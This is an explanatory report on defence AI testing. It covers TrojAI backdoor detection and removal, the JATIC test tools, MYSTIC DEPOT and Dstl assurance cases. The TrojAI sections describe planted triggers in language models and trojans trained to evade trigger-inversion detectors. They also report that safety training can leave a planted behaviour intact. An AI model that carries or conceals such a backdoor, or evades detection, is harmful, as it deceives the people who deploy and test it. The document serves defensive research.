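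Withholding the test models prevented the performers from examining them by hand, which mattered because IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically. Sending the models out would have been simpler and would have let researchers watch their programs run. Withholding them required extra engineering, since research software often needs its author on hand to fix it. NIST continued to withhold test data in a testing platform it introduced in 2026.

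Teams can still learn about withheld models from their detectors' scores. Each score lets a team see whether its latest change helped on the test set, so after dozens of attempts a detector may fit models the team has never seen. The holdout set was meant to detect this. If a detector did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, its developers had probably been fitting it to the leaderboard.

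### What a confident mistake costs

For every model, a detector had to output a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the model contained a trojan. NIST first ranked detectors by their cross-entropy, which for one model is

−ln(p) if the model has a trojan, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean.

The final score is the average across all models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693, whichever models have trojans. An output of 0.9 on a trojaned model scores 0.105, but an output of 0.99 on a clean model scores 4.6.

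To beat an early round, a detector had to score 0.345 or less, about half the score for guessing. Suppose a detector examines ten models and is right about nine of them with 90% confidence. The tenth is clean, but the detector gives it a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor. The average score is then 0.325, which beats the round. Had the detector given the tenth model a probability of 0.99, the average would have been 0.555, well above the limit, even though its yes-or-no answers for all ten models would have been the same.

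In the August 2020 round, a detector from Indiana University ranked the models clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, almost nine times the score for always outputting 0.5. Teams learned to keep their outputs away from 0 and 1, which improves the score without finding any more trojans. If a team never goes above 0.95 or below 0.05, for instance, the penalty for any single mistake is at most 3.0.

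NIST eventually switched to ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model receives a higher output than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The switch let performers concentrate on telling the models apart, but AUC does not measure confidence. A detector that outputs 0.51 for every trojaned model and 0.50 for every clean one has a perfect AUC, while its cross-entropy is 0.683, hardly better than guessing. An official who has one model to accept or reject needs to know where to set the threshold and how far to trust the output, so the old cross-entropy penalty for confident mistakes was probably useful to them.

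### Reading the weights

The performers developed two main families of detectors. One, weight analysis, looks for traces of a trojan in a model's weights without running the model. Developers calculate statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average weight and measures of the layer's mathematical structure. They then train a much smaller program on the published models' statistics to tell clean models from trojaned ones.

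One trace that is easy to understand appears in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trojan makes the classifier label every picture with the trigger as a "stop sign", that class covers a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights tend to have a larger total. The San Diego team therefore checked whether one row's total stood out from the rest.

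Comparing weights across models is harder because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections can move every weight without changing how the network works. One remedy is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. On small digit-recognition networks with different random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But on one type of road-sign classifier that developers had adapted from a common starting model, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, because the weights were already in matching positions and sorting discarded that information. Whether to sort depends on how the supplier trained the model, which the buyer may not know.

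Weight analysis is fast. ICSI's detector usually needed between 9 and 50 minutes to process all the models in a round, though one round of object detectors took 34 hours. But weight analysis needs many labelled models that resemble the suspect one. It is also harder to use on large models, because a trojan can consist of many tiny changes across millions of weights, none of which stands out.

### Working backwards to the trigger

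Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the trojan. A detector might start with ordinary pictures of one road sign and calculate how changes to the pixels affect the model's output. It then adjusts a small patch until the patch makes the model misread nearly all the pictures in the same way. If it finds such a patch, the model is suspect. The search also gives engineers a candidate trigger to examine and test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

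Backdoors are hard to find because the mistake they cause isn't known in advance. A classifier with 100 classes has 9,900 possible pairs of a true class and a wrong one. Purdue's K-Arm method focused mostly on the classes where the search was making progress, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. The problem was worse for models that find several objects in a picture, where existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, against a limit of ten minutes in one round. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising parts of the search early.

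Text needs a different approach because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can. Purdue's researchers let the search use weighted mixtures of all the words in a vocabulary, then gradually forced it to settle on a single word. Another Purdue method, PICCOLO, looked only for words likely to be part of a trigger, then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them. PICCOLO took first place in two rounds.

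### Results by type of model

The best trigger-inversion methods had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on the first four rounds of image classifiers, and 0.92 to 0.95 on the text models of 2021 and early 2022. The table shows the best figures performers reported for later rounds. A dash means their main results tables contain no figure.

| Type of model | Round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion and related methods (AUC) |
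|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malicious PDF detection | December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Malicious Android app detection | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
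| Large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Some methods in the last column study how a model reacts to its inputs and do not reconstruct a trigger. SRI's detector for game-playing agents, for example, measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's decisions. A clean agent reacted against moving into lava, while a trojaned one did not.

These scores are impressive, but they cannot be compared directly across rounds because the testers changed the difficulty. Before the Android round, they tried known detection methods on their own models to make the round hard. A fall from 0.99 to 0.72 may therefore mean that the detectors got worse, that backdoors were harder to detect in that type of model, or that the testers made the test harder.

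The two object-detection rounds are easier to interpret. The August 2022 round used two model designs and one set of pictures, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. In February 2023 the testers varied both the designs and the pictures. One weight-analysis method fell from 0.96 to 0.52, which is about chance, and ICSI's scored 0.75. Trigger inversion stayed at 0.93. Weight analysis seems to have learned what trojans do to particular designs, while trigger inversion came closer to detecting the trojan itself.

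### Detectors that fitted their round

The test teams ran detectors on models from rounds other than the ones they were built for. They chose three rounds of image classifiers, so the type of task stayed the same. A detector from Arm and San Diego did well in the round it was built for and poorly in the rounds before and after it. Some later detectors from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers worked in more than one round, which the testers considered a success for the programme.

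The testers also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets. In the February 2021 round, three successive entries from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the published models and badly on the withheld ones. Their next entry did worse on the published models but better on the withheld ones, and it met the round's target. Without withheld data, the first three would have looked better. The testers found no sign in the holdout scores that the teams they examined had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts.

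Moving a method to a new type of model was harder still. One SRI method had an AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on detectors of malicious PDFs, but 0.51 on the object detectors of February 2023. Reese and colleagues write that a method's general idea often carried over, but that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. SRI's detector for game-playing agents needed no adjustment, but it only moved from one version of the lava game to a more varied one. Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.98.

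Even a good, precise score on the tested models can be a poor guide to how a detector will perform on others. *Results*, NIST's guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores do not indicate a detector's general quality. The testers estimated that the settings they could vary in the February 2021 round, such as model design and trigger type, allowed about 900 million combinations, but they had only around 300 models to analyse.

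### Natural trojans

Some clean models, in which nobody planted a trojan, behave as if they had one. If a classifier's training images show cows only on grass, it may use the grass to recognise cows, so a patch of green can change its answer. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans.

The test teams looked for weaknesses by checking whether a model's errors depended on circumstances that should not matter. They sorted the images by hour, place and cloud cover, and compared the model's performance inside and outside each range. For images of military facilities, performance on those taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from performance on the rest by about 14 times what chance variation would typically produce. Although the researchers called this work exploratory and had searched many ranges for the largest difference, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. An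 adversary who found it could exploit it without altering the model.

Natural trojans cause false alarms because trigger inversion finds a patch that changes the model's answers but does not easily reveal whether the weakness was planted. Purdue's Ex-Ray method tries to separate natural trojans from planted ones. It first identifies which internal features distinguish, say, two road signs in clean pictures. If the suspicious patch changes mainly those same features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one earlier detector by 17% to 41%.

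Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the user wants to know. An intelligence agency that suspects sabotage would be misled by a natural trojan and might blame an innocent supplier. An engineer who only wants a reliable classifier has good reason to reject the model whether or not someone planted the trojan. The leaderboard scored detectors by the agency's standard, so a detector lost marks for flagging a model that had a serious flaw but no planted backdoor.

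### Removing a trojan

A large model is expensive to replace, so IARPA also asked performers to repair trojaned models. The testers scored the repairs by their fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀.

Here A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates (how often the trigger works) before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the corresponding accuracies on ordinary inputs. If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, only the second factor counts, because there is no backdoor to remove but the repair can still reduce accuracy.

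An SRI method for image classifiers compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects it where necessary. It reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. The trigger still worked about 7% of the time. That is a big improvement, but an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

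The results for language models were much worse. The best entry on the leaderboard in late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of about 66%. Another entry reduced the rate to about 40%, but the repaired models scored 25% on a four-choice general-knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that training a smaller model to imitate a larger one was a fairly reliable way to remove some of the triggers. The final report, however, calls complete removal an unsolved problem. It also cites research in which safety training failed to remove a planted behaviour from a language model and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better. A failed repair of that kind could be worse than none, because the model would pass more tests while keeping the planted behaviour.

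### Perfect scores on language models

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, even though two separate teams had perfect scores on them in April 2024. They call these models an "unsolved security challenge" and say the models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

BAIT, another Purdue method, achieved one of the perfect scores. It looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. When a model has learned to give one fixed reply, the first word of that reply makes the rest very likely. BAIT therefore tries each word in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and flags the model if an unusually predictable sentence follows. Purdue also tested BAIT on three commercial models and on 110 openly available ones that the university had adapted, and reports an average AUC of 0.98.

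The TrojAI round, however, had only 12 test models. If half had trojans, finding all six would show, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate was at least 61%. The trojans were also unusually easy to find. Each paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed reply, and the models had learned the phrases so thoroughly that they revealed them. When the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given the word "mercury" would supply the other two words. The testers recognised this and made later trojans subtler. In one, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product, in different words each time, which is much harder to detect by searching for one predictable sentence. The testers prepared 136 such test models for a round in October 2024, but the main table of trigger-inversion results ends with the April round.

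The number of possible triggers is a stronger reason for pessimism. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments, which can form about 28 trillion different sequences of three. A trigger can also be a topic, such as computer science, which leaves no phrase to reconstruct. The pessimistic conclusion is plausible, but it is based more on this reasoning than on a measured failure to detect such trojans. The programme's experiments also used models with at most nine billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the much larger models that companies now sell.

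### From planted trojans to real ones

TrojAI's great advantage was that the testers knew which models had trojans, so they could count how many a detector missed. That isn't possible for models on a public website, because nobody knows which of them have trojans. Researchers outside the programme have also used the published models. The Alan Turing Institute, for example, used them to develop a kind of firewall for game-playing agents.

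About half of TrojAI's models had trojans, but trojans are presumably much rarer outside the test. If a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models, 90% of its alarms on a TrojAI test set would be right. If the same detector scanned 100,000 public models, of which 100 had trojans, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% would be right. Its AUC would be the same in both cases. An agency checking a single model before buying it may accept a 10% risk of a needless investigation. For scanning a whole website of models, the detector would be nearly useless without a second, more careful check.

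The testers planted their trojans before the performers learned to find them, but a real attacker could read the performers' papers and design a trojan to avoid their methods. Researchers in the programme showed that this is possible for trigger inversion by training trojaned models in a way that disrupted the search for the trigger while the trojan still worked.

Reese and colleagues therefore advise organisations to combine detectors with input filters, checks on where data and models come from, and continued monitoring in use. They report that experiments with TrojAI's methods on models from public collections had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, and that hidden triggers were not yet appearing outside research. This is mildly reassuring, though the same methods would miss some trojans. Other researchers found harmful models in a public collection, but these carried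 ordinary malicious code that did not need a trigger.

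## JATIC: shared testing software for the US military

TrojAI could call on four government-funded test organisations with specialists in machine learning. An ordinary military programme that buys an AI model has much less help, and its testers may have spent their careers on aircraft or radios. In 2023 the National Academies found the Air Force's usual test sequence unsuited to AI and urged the service's testers to write AI-specific procedures as soon as possible. There was still time to do so, since the committee's interviews suggested that, classified work aside, the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes. Of the 80 Air Force AI projects the Pentagon had counted by April 2021, 74 used research and development money.

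The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) found gaps in AI testing across the department. Its presentation for possible government partners, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, says that testers knew too little about AI, their tools were hard to move between programmes, and few tools could reproduce realistic conditions. Programmes were paying for their own test resources but wanted central support. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, a company that builds some of the shared tools, describes the result as fragmented, with each programme writing software that might not work with other programmes' software.

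CDAO responded with written guidance on four kinds of testing and with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible software tools for the first kind.

### Four kinds of test

Each part of the guidance, which CDAO calls a framework, covers a different kind of test. Model testing examines the trained model and its data on their own. Systems integration testing examines the model inside the equipment that will carry it. Human-systems integration testing checks whether the equipment helps people understand a situation and make decisions, and operational testing checks whether they can use it to carry out realistic missions against realistic adversaries.

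A system can pass one of these and fail the next. Suppose a model finds nearly all the vehicles in a collection of stored aerial images. The drone's onboard computer might shrink each image to save memory, so that small vehicles disappear. If engineers fix that, operators may still ignore the alerts because there are too many. And a unit that trusts the alerts may receive them too late to act before the vehicles move.

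CDAO wants guidebooks and sample code for particular uses to help testers with no background in machine learning reach what it calls an "80-90% solution". This is a sensible aim when specialists are scarce, but the unsolved part probably includes the unusual conditions in which learned models tend to fail.

The presentation also gives lessons from CDAO's work with programmes. A team's first division of data into training and test sets will almost certainly be wrong, as will its first choice of measurements, so it should save some data for later. For instance, a team might begin by counting correctly labelled images and then learn that operators care more about false alarms per hour. If it has already used all its images, it will have to test the revised model on images the developers have seen.

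### Who built the tools

JATIC covers only model testing because, according to CDAO, a tool for testing models can serve many missions, while the later kinds of test require detailed knowledge of a particular system. JATIC began with two tasks, image classification and object detection.

CDAO paid for the programme, and companies and one university wrote most of the software. MIT Lincoln Laboratory publishes the common interface, MAITE, and its ASERT project develops tools similar to JATIC's. Some of the other tools existed before JATIC, including Armory, which came from DARPA's research on deliberate deception.

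| Tool | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MAITE | MIT | Lets separately written models, datasets and measurements work together |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Kitware | Simulates haze, blur, vibration and other degradation of images |
| XAI Toolkit | Kitware | Shows which parts of an image influenced a model's answer |
| DataEval | ARiA | Analyses datasets and detects changes in incoming data |
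| Terminus | MORSE Corp | Divides data into training and test sets without favouring some groups |
| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Finds probable mistakes in the labels |
| Gradient | MORSE Corp | Turns test results into standard PowerPoint reports |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Attacks models with deliberately altered inputs, and supplies defences |
| Armory | Two Six | Runs large evaluations of such attacks and defences |

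CDAO intends JATIC for the test teams in each programme. They can use it to measure a model, and the armed services still decide whether to field it.

### One interface for many models

Tools from different authors rarely fit together. A model may need images in a different format from the dataset's, or list its detections in an order that the scoring program cannot read. Testers then write small adapters, which take time to write and break easily. With ten models and eight datasets, they might need a separate adapter for each of the 80 pairings. If everyone follows one interface, each model and dataset needs only one adapter, for a total of 18. Adding five kinds of simulated degradation raises the total to 23, and testers can combine the parts into 400 test runs.

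MAITE defines five types of component. A dataset supplies images, each with its correct answer and a record of details such as the weather. A data loader groups the images into batches, and an augmentation alters a batch, for example by adding haze. The model receives the batch and returns its predictions, which a metric compares with the correct answers. A tester can replace any one component without changing the others.

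Any model is compatible with MAITE if it has functions with the right names that accept and return the right kinds of data, so developers don't have to build their software on MAITE's code. A type checker, which reads a program without running it, can confirm that a model meets these requirements before a test begins.

The checker cannot confirm that two parts use data with the same meaning. Suppose a model uses 3 for lorries and 4 for buses, and the dataset does the reverse. The numbers are all valid, so the check passes. If lorries and buses make up a tenth of the objects, a perfect model would score 90%, and the tester might well blame the model.

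MAITE also sets no standard for assembling a complete test, and it keeps no central record of what testers ran. Two teams using it may choose different images, settings and thresholds. The shared software makes their results easier to compare, but someone still has to get the teams to agree on those choices.

### A detector in fog

The value of the tools is easier to see with a worked example. Suppose a detector gives the right answer for 98% of images taken in clear weather and 68% of images taken in fog. The supplier's test set has 10% fog, so the overall score is

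0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%.

The Army plans to use the detector in a region where half the images will be foggy. There it will score

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 68% = 83%.

The difference of 12 points is due to distribution shift alone.

Testers can predict the effect of such a shift if they report the score for each condition separately. The dataset records the weather for each image, so a tester can run the same MAITE evaluation once on the clear images and once on the foggy ones. If a share f of a region's images is foggy, the expected score there is 98 − 30f per cent, so an officer can calculate it for any region without a new test.

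Dividing the data makes the numbers less certain. If the test set has 1,000 images, the overall score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence. But only 100 of those images are foggy, so the 68% score for fog has a margin of about 9 points, which leaves the forecast for the Army's region uncertain by between 4 and 5 points. To reduce the margin for fog to 3 points, the tester would need about 930 foggy images. Few test sets have that many images of every condition that matters, and dividing the data further by snow, dust, night and camera soon makes the groups very small.

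DataEval helps testers find such problems in the data before they run the model, by looking for gaps in coverage and imbalances. If most of the foggy pictures also show lorries on bridges, the 68% may be due more to the bridges than to the fog. The labels need checking too, because the people who marked the vehicles had to find them through the same fog. Some of the 32 apparent mistakes might therefore be labelling errors, which RealLabel looks for by comparing the labels with the model's predictions.

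### Simulated fog

Real foggy images may be expensive or impossible to collect, so testers can also make artificial ones. *v1.0.0*, the release notes for NRTK's first stable version, lists 27 ways to alter a still image. They range from simple changes in brightness to haze, water droplets on the lens, and blur calculated from the physics of a camera. The tester can increase an effect in steps and run the detector at each step.

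For the detector in the example, a tester would take the 900 clear images and add haze in steps. Suppose accuracy stays above 95% for the first few steps and then falls quickly to 70%. Every version shows the same vehicles in the same places, so the haze must have caused the fall. Real foggy images usually differ from clear ones in other ways too, so they do not allow such a clean comparison. The tester also learns roughly how thick the haze must be before accuracy drops, which helps decide where to collect real images.

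Artificial haze may not affect a detector as real fog does, and adding effects one after another can give a different result from nature, where they act together. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes the results as "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them as the only validation of a model, for certification, or for precise predictions of performance. As of February 2026, NRTK's developers had verified that the software worked correctly and gave repeatable results, but they were still collecting real degraded images to find out how realistic the simulations were.

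They also listed independent validation as in progress, but their evidence was a series of conference papers. A speaker from Kitware, which makes the toolkit, presented at least one of these, according to the company's *NAML 2026* (2026). Presenting work to other specialists is useful, but a check by someone outside the company would be much better evidence. For now, the simulations are good for comparing two detectors or finding a weak point, but testers shouldn't replace the 68% with a figure from simulated haze.

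### Watching for change in use

Once the detector is in service, nobody has time to mark the correct answer on every image, so its accuracy is unknown. A drift monitor instead compares the incoming images with those from the test. DataEval includes tools for doing this.

In a simple version, the monitor might measure contrast, which fog reduces. Suppose 10% of the test images had low contrast. A batch of 200 new images should contain about 20 low-contrast images, and chance would rarely raise the number above 30. If 100 images in the batch have low contrast, the monitor raises an alarm. An analyst looks at the batch, finds that half the images are foggy, and uses the earlier results to estimate an accuracy of 83%.

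That estimate holds only if the new fog resembles the old and nothing else has changed. A monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as fresh snow that the detector handles well. And some harmful changes leave the images looking the same, so a monitor that relies only on image statistics will miss them. If an enemy starts to carry troops in civilian lorries, for example, the pictures still show ordinary lorries, but "civilian" is now the wrong answer.

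Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. The National Academies expect users to compare an AI system with the way they did the job before. Suppose analysts working without the detector find the right answer for 80% of images in any weather. The detector is slightly better overall, at 83%, but it is far better in clear weather and clearly worse in fog. The best plan is therefore to use the detector on clear days and the analysts on foggy ones, which gives 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%. An officer who had seen only the overall scores would have no reason to consider this plan.

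### Agreeing on the requirements first

Testers can check how a model handles fog only if somebody has thought to ask about it. MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is a method and software package that the Software Engineering Institute developed with the US Army. The people who will use a model and the people who will build it first negotiate and write down what the model is for, what data is available, what equipment it will run on and how well it must perform. Developers turn these points into specific test cases, and the software compares the results with the agreed thresholds and produces a report.

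For the detector, the users might begin by asking for something that "works in bad weather", which a developer cannot test. The two sides might then agree that the detector must give the right answer for at least 80% of images taken in fog, within one second, on the tablet that the unit carries. The detector in the example is right for only 68% of those images, so it fails, whatever its overall score. The two sides need to set the figure before the test, because people who have spent two years on a detector that reaches 68% will find reasons to accept 65%.

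MLTE produces a list of success rates that a learned model must reach under named conditions. The list is not a complete specification, and its quality depends on the negotiation that produced it. If all the users in the negotiation have served in deserts, they may never mention fog, and the detector could pass every test on the list but fail when a unit uses it in fog. MLTE makes verification possible, and it improves the chances of validation by involving users early.

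MLTE and JATIC would go together well. A team could use MLTE to decide what to measure and the JATIC tools to measure it.

### Use and upkeep

Much less is public about who uses these tools than about the tools themselves. CDAO's presentation reports widespread interest among programmes but names none that adopted JATIC. This omission is weak evidence of low adoption, because the presentation seems to date from JATIC's early days. It lists MAITE under a name that its developers dropped in December 2023. MAITE's *Changelog* (2025) attributes a large redesign in March 2024 to the experiences of a "growing userbase", but does not identify the users. Kitware has applied NRTK to models that detect ships and other objects at sea, and presented the work in a restricted session of a naval workshop. NRTK's developers still describe user feedback on the realism of its simulations as limited.

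Military teams do not usually publish their test methods, so JATIC's tools may be more widely used than is publicly known. The best evidence that the tools matter would be a JATIC result that changed a decision to field a system, but there is no public example of this.

The software itself is still being updated. piwheels' *maite* (2025), a public catalogue of releases, lists five versions of MAITE between April and December 2025. xaitk-jatic's *0.8.1* records that Kitware updated its explanation tool for a still later version. PyPI (2026), the main public library of Python software, shows new releases of MLTE in February 2026 and of ARiA's MAITE-compatible datasets in March. MAITE has not yet reached version 1.0, which usually signals that developers intend to stop making changes that break other people's programs. The March 2024 redesign broke such programs. A test team that wants to repeat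 an evaluation years later should therefore keep a copy of every version it used.

The larger limitation is JATIC's scope. Its main tools are for vision models, and NRTK's developers had not finished adding video support in early 2026. NRTK's default settings are designed for ordinary colour images, so infrared and radar images need extra work. JATIC is suited to testing a single AI element, such as a target detector. The National Academies distinguish such an element from a complete system built around several of them, and from a joint system in which a person and a machine share a task. CDAO has written guidance for both kinds of system, but a test team has to find or write much of the software itself.

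JATIC also began before the Pentagon's interest turned to large language models. A program can mark an image classifier's answers because they come from a fixed list, but a model's summary of intelligence reports can be wrong in many ways, and two experts may disagree about whether it is good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses such as summarising.

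### MYSTIC DEPOT

On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to work on MYSTIC DEPOT, a much broader project than JATIC. DIU runs it jointly with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One part is an evaluation harness, software that gives tasks to an AI system, collects the answers and scores them. The other is a set of benchmarks, which are the tasks and the rules for marking them.

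The harness should work with any AI system from any supplier. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, it must run on unclassified and classified networks, including air-gapped ones, which have no outside connection. It should test new models automatically as they arrive, attack them with hostile prompts, and simulate poor battlefield communications. The government intends to use it across many programmes.

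The request also calls for comparisons of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) quotes the announcement as saying that an evaluation must show whether such teams do better than either one alone. They may not, because people can accept wrong answers from the AI. In the fog example, analysts who accepted every answer from the detector would fall from 80% to 68%, and testing the detector by itself would not show this drop. JATIC leaves this part of the problem to written guidance.

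Companies must also explain how they would write the benchmarks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) reports that the tasks should reflect particular missions, be hard to game, separate better systems from worse ones, and use openly available models as a baseline. The baseline can show when a benchmark is too easy to guide a purchase. For example, if an openly available model scores 96% on 200 questions and three commercial models score 97% or 98%, the differences could easily be chance.

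DIU gave companies 13 days to respond and does not appear to have announced a winner. It used a commercial solutions opening, a procedure in which the government describes a problem broadly and companies propose their own solutions. DIU says the broad description allows for solutions its staff had not thought of.

Buying the harness would probably be faster than having a laboratory build one, because companies already have software for testing commercial models and the laboratories are short of staff. Speed matters because developers release new models every few months. Using one harness for many programmes would also reduce the duplication that CDAO complained about and prevent suppliers from choosing the test on which their own models do best.

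The main risk is a conflict of interest, because a company that sells an evaluation harness may also sell AI models, or hope for business from firms that do. The rules that keep an FFRDC out of competition with industry would not apply to it. The company would also learn what the tests contain, and benchmarks are of little use once developers can train on them. TrojAI dealt with this by keeping its test models on a government server, and NIST offers companies tests on data they have not seen. An air-gapped harness could offer similar protection if the government runs the model on its own computers. If the harness sends its questions to a model on the model supplier's servers, the supplier can record them and may learn what a later test will contain.

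The Pentagon could reduce these risks by buying the harness from one company and keeping the benchmarks in its own laboratories. That would be slower, because good tasks take time to write and require people who know the missions. The Pentagon would also need the right to inspect the scoring code. Anyone can check the public JATIC tools for mistakes, but a company may treat its scoring methods as a trade secret, and officials would then have to accept scores without seeing how they were calculated. Military Times reports that DIU wants a standard architecture with replaceable parts. If the contract requires this, the Pentagon could change suppliers and keep its tests. Otherwise, switching to another company's harness after a few years would mean rerunning all the old tests before comparing new models with those already in use.

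## Assurance cases at Dstl and in US defence research

An official who has to approve a drone needs to know what its scores from an evaluation harness imply for the people and places it will fly over. An assurance case explains this in writing so that others can check the reasoning. British defence already used such documents, usually called safety cases, for conventional equipment. Dstl, the UK defence ministry's laboratory, has been working on versions for AI since at least 2020.

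### Claims, arguments and evidence

Dstl paid Adelard, a London safety consultancy, to write templates for assurance cases about autonomous systems with learned components. In these templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the drone is acceptably safe". Evidence is factual material, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. The top claim is usually too vague to test, so the writers divide it into smaller claims until each one at the bottom is specific enough for evidence to support or refute. An assumption is a claim made without support.

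Each step also needs a reason it works, called a side claim in the templates. If a writer divides "the drone is safe" into "safe by day" and "safe by night", the side claim is that day and night cover every case, which a reviewer might question by asking about dusk.

### A drone that has to land by itself

Suppose an Army surveillance drone loses its radio link and has to land by itself. A detector searches images from a downward-facing camera for people, and the drone lands only where the detector finds none. The team wants to claim that landing this way is acceptably safe in daylight on open ground, and it might divide that claim into four smaller ones.

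| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a person in the landing area 99% of the time is safe enough | Hazard analysis, agreed with the officer who owns the risk | People are rarely near the landing sites |
| The detector notices people at least 99% of the time | 299 separate trial landings with a person present and no misses | Flights in service resemble the trials, with the same camera, light and search height |
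| The drone stays in the air if the camera fails | Tests with the camera covered or unplugged | The battery has enough charge for a second attempt |
| The drone in service remains the one the team tested | Records of software and parts | Crews keep the records up to date |

British safety cases for military land systems often have a similar outline: the requirements are right, the design meets them, and the system will go on meeting them in service.

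The least obvious step is in the second row. To apply the result of the 299 trial landings to flights in service, the team has to treat the trials as a substitute for those flights. The side claim is that the trials and the flights in service are alike in everything that affects the detector.

A year later the manufacturer stops making the camera, and the Army fits a newer one with a wider lens. A lens with a field of view θ covers a strip of ground 2h × tan(θ/2) wide from height h. At the detector's search height of 50 metres, the old 40-degree lens covered about 36 metres, and the new 80-degree lens covers about 84. If both cameras produce pictures 1,920 pixels wide, a person half a metre across shrinks from about 26 pixels to 11, less than half the size of the people in the detector's training images.

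The detector is unchanged and the trial results are still correct, but they no longer support the second claim, so the top claim fails too. The third claim also needs new tests, because the drone may not recognise a fault in the new camera. The first claim is unaffected. A written case lets an engineer trace these effects in an afternoon, if someone recorded "the same camera" as an assumption.

The team could search from 22 metres, so that people appear the same size in the picture as before. Colour, blur and distortion would still differ, so the team would need new trials. If it flew 59 landings without a miss, it could claim only 95%. It could then fly another 240, or ask the officer who owns the risk to accept the lower figure. It could not simply add the old trials to the new ones, because that would assume the cameras are equivalent, which is in doubt.

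### Dstl's advice

In the drone example, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) would pay, a company would probably build the detector, and the project team would gather evidence from its own tests and the supplier's. A senior officer or official would decide on its use. Dstl's role is to do research, commission work such as Adelard's, and advise.

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a "biscuit book" short enough to read over tea, recommends evidence about both the process, such as records of how a supplier checked its image labels, and the product, such as trial landings. It also recommends that teams look for evidence against their own system, and suggests that a team that finds none probably hasn't looked hard enough.

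The guide distinguishes test inputs expected in normal use from those caused by a fault or an attack. For the drone, these might be a person in a field, a person seen through a cracked lens, and a person in clothing designed to fool the detector. Testers who count only the total number of pictures could neglect the last two. The guide calls for new tests whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes, including the computer, since a small onboard processor may store numbers less precisely than the one used for training.

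Dstl acknowledges that nobody has settled how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk. Teams with AI systems have to argue each case separately, without the decades of agreed good practice that aviation can draw on.

The ministry's rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A senior official at the ministry's headquarters owns this directive, but Dstl's influence is easy to see. JSP 936 calls for data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, a list taken from a 2021 paper by Rob Ashmore of Dstl and two co-authors, which Dstl's guide also cites. A later progress report, MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), refers readers to the guide and repeats, almost word for word, its warning about using systems too soon or too late.

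### What JSP 936 requires

The directive covers all defence projects that develop or use AI, from the first idea to disposal. It exempts such things as public search engines, predictive text and office software used for low-risk work. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. JSP 936 gives some duties to particular officers and leaves each organisation to allocate many of the others. The main compulsory steps are these:

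| Stage | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a project | Project team | Assess ethical risks, take legal advice and analyse the hazards AI introduces |
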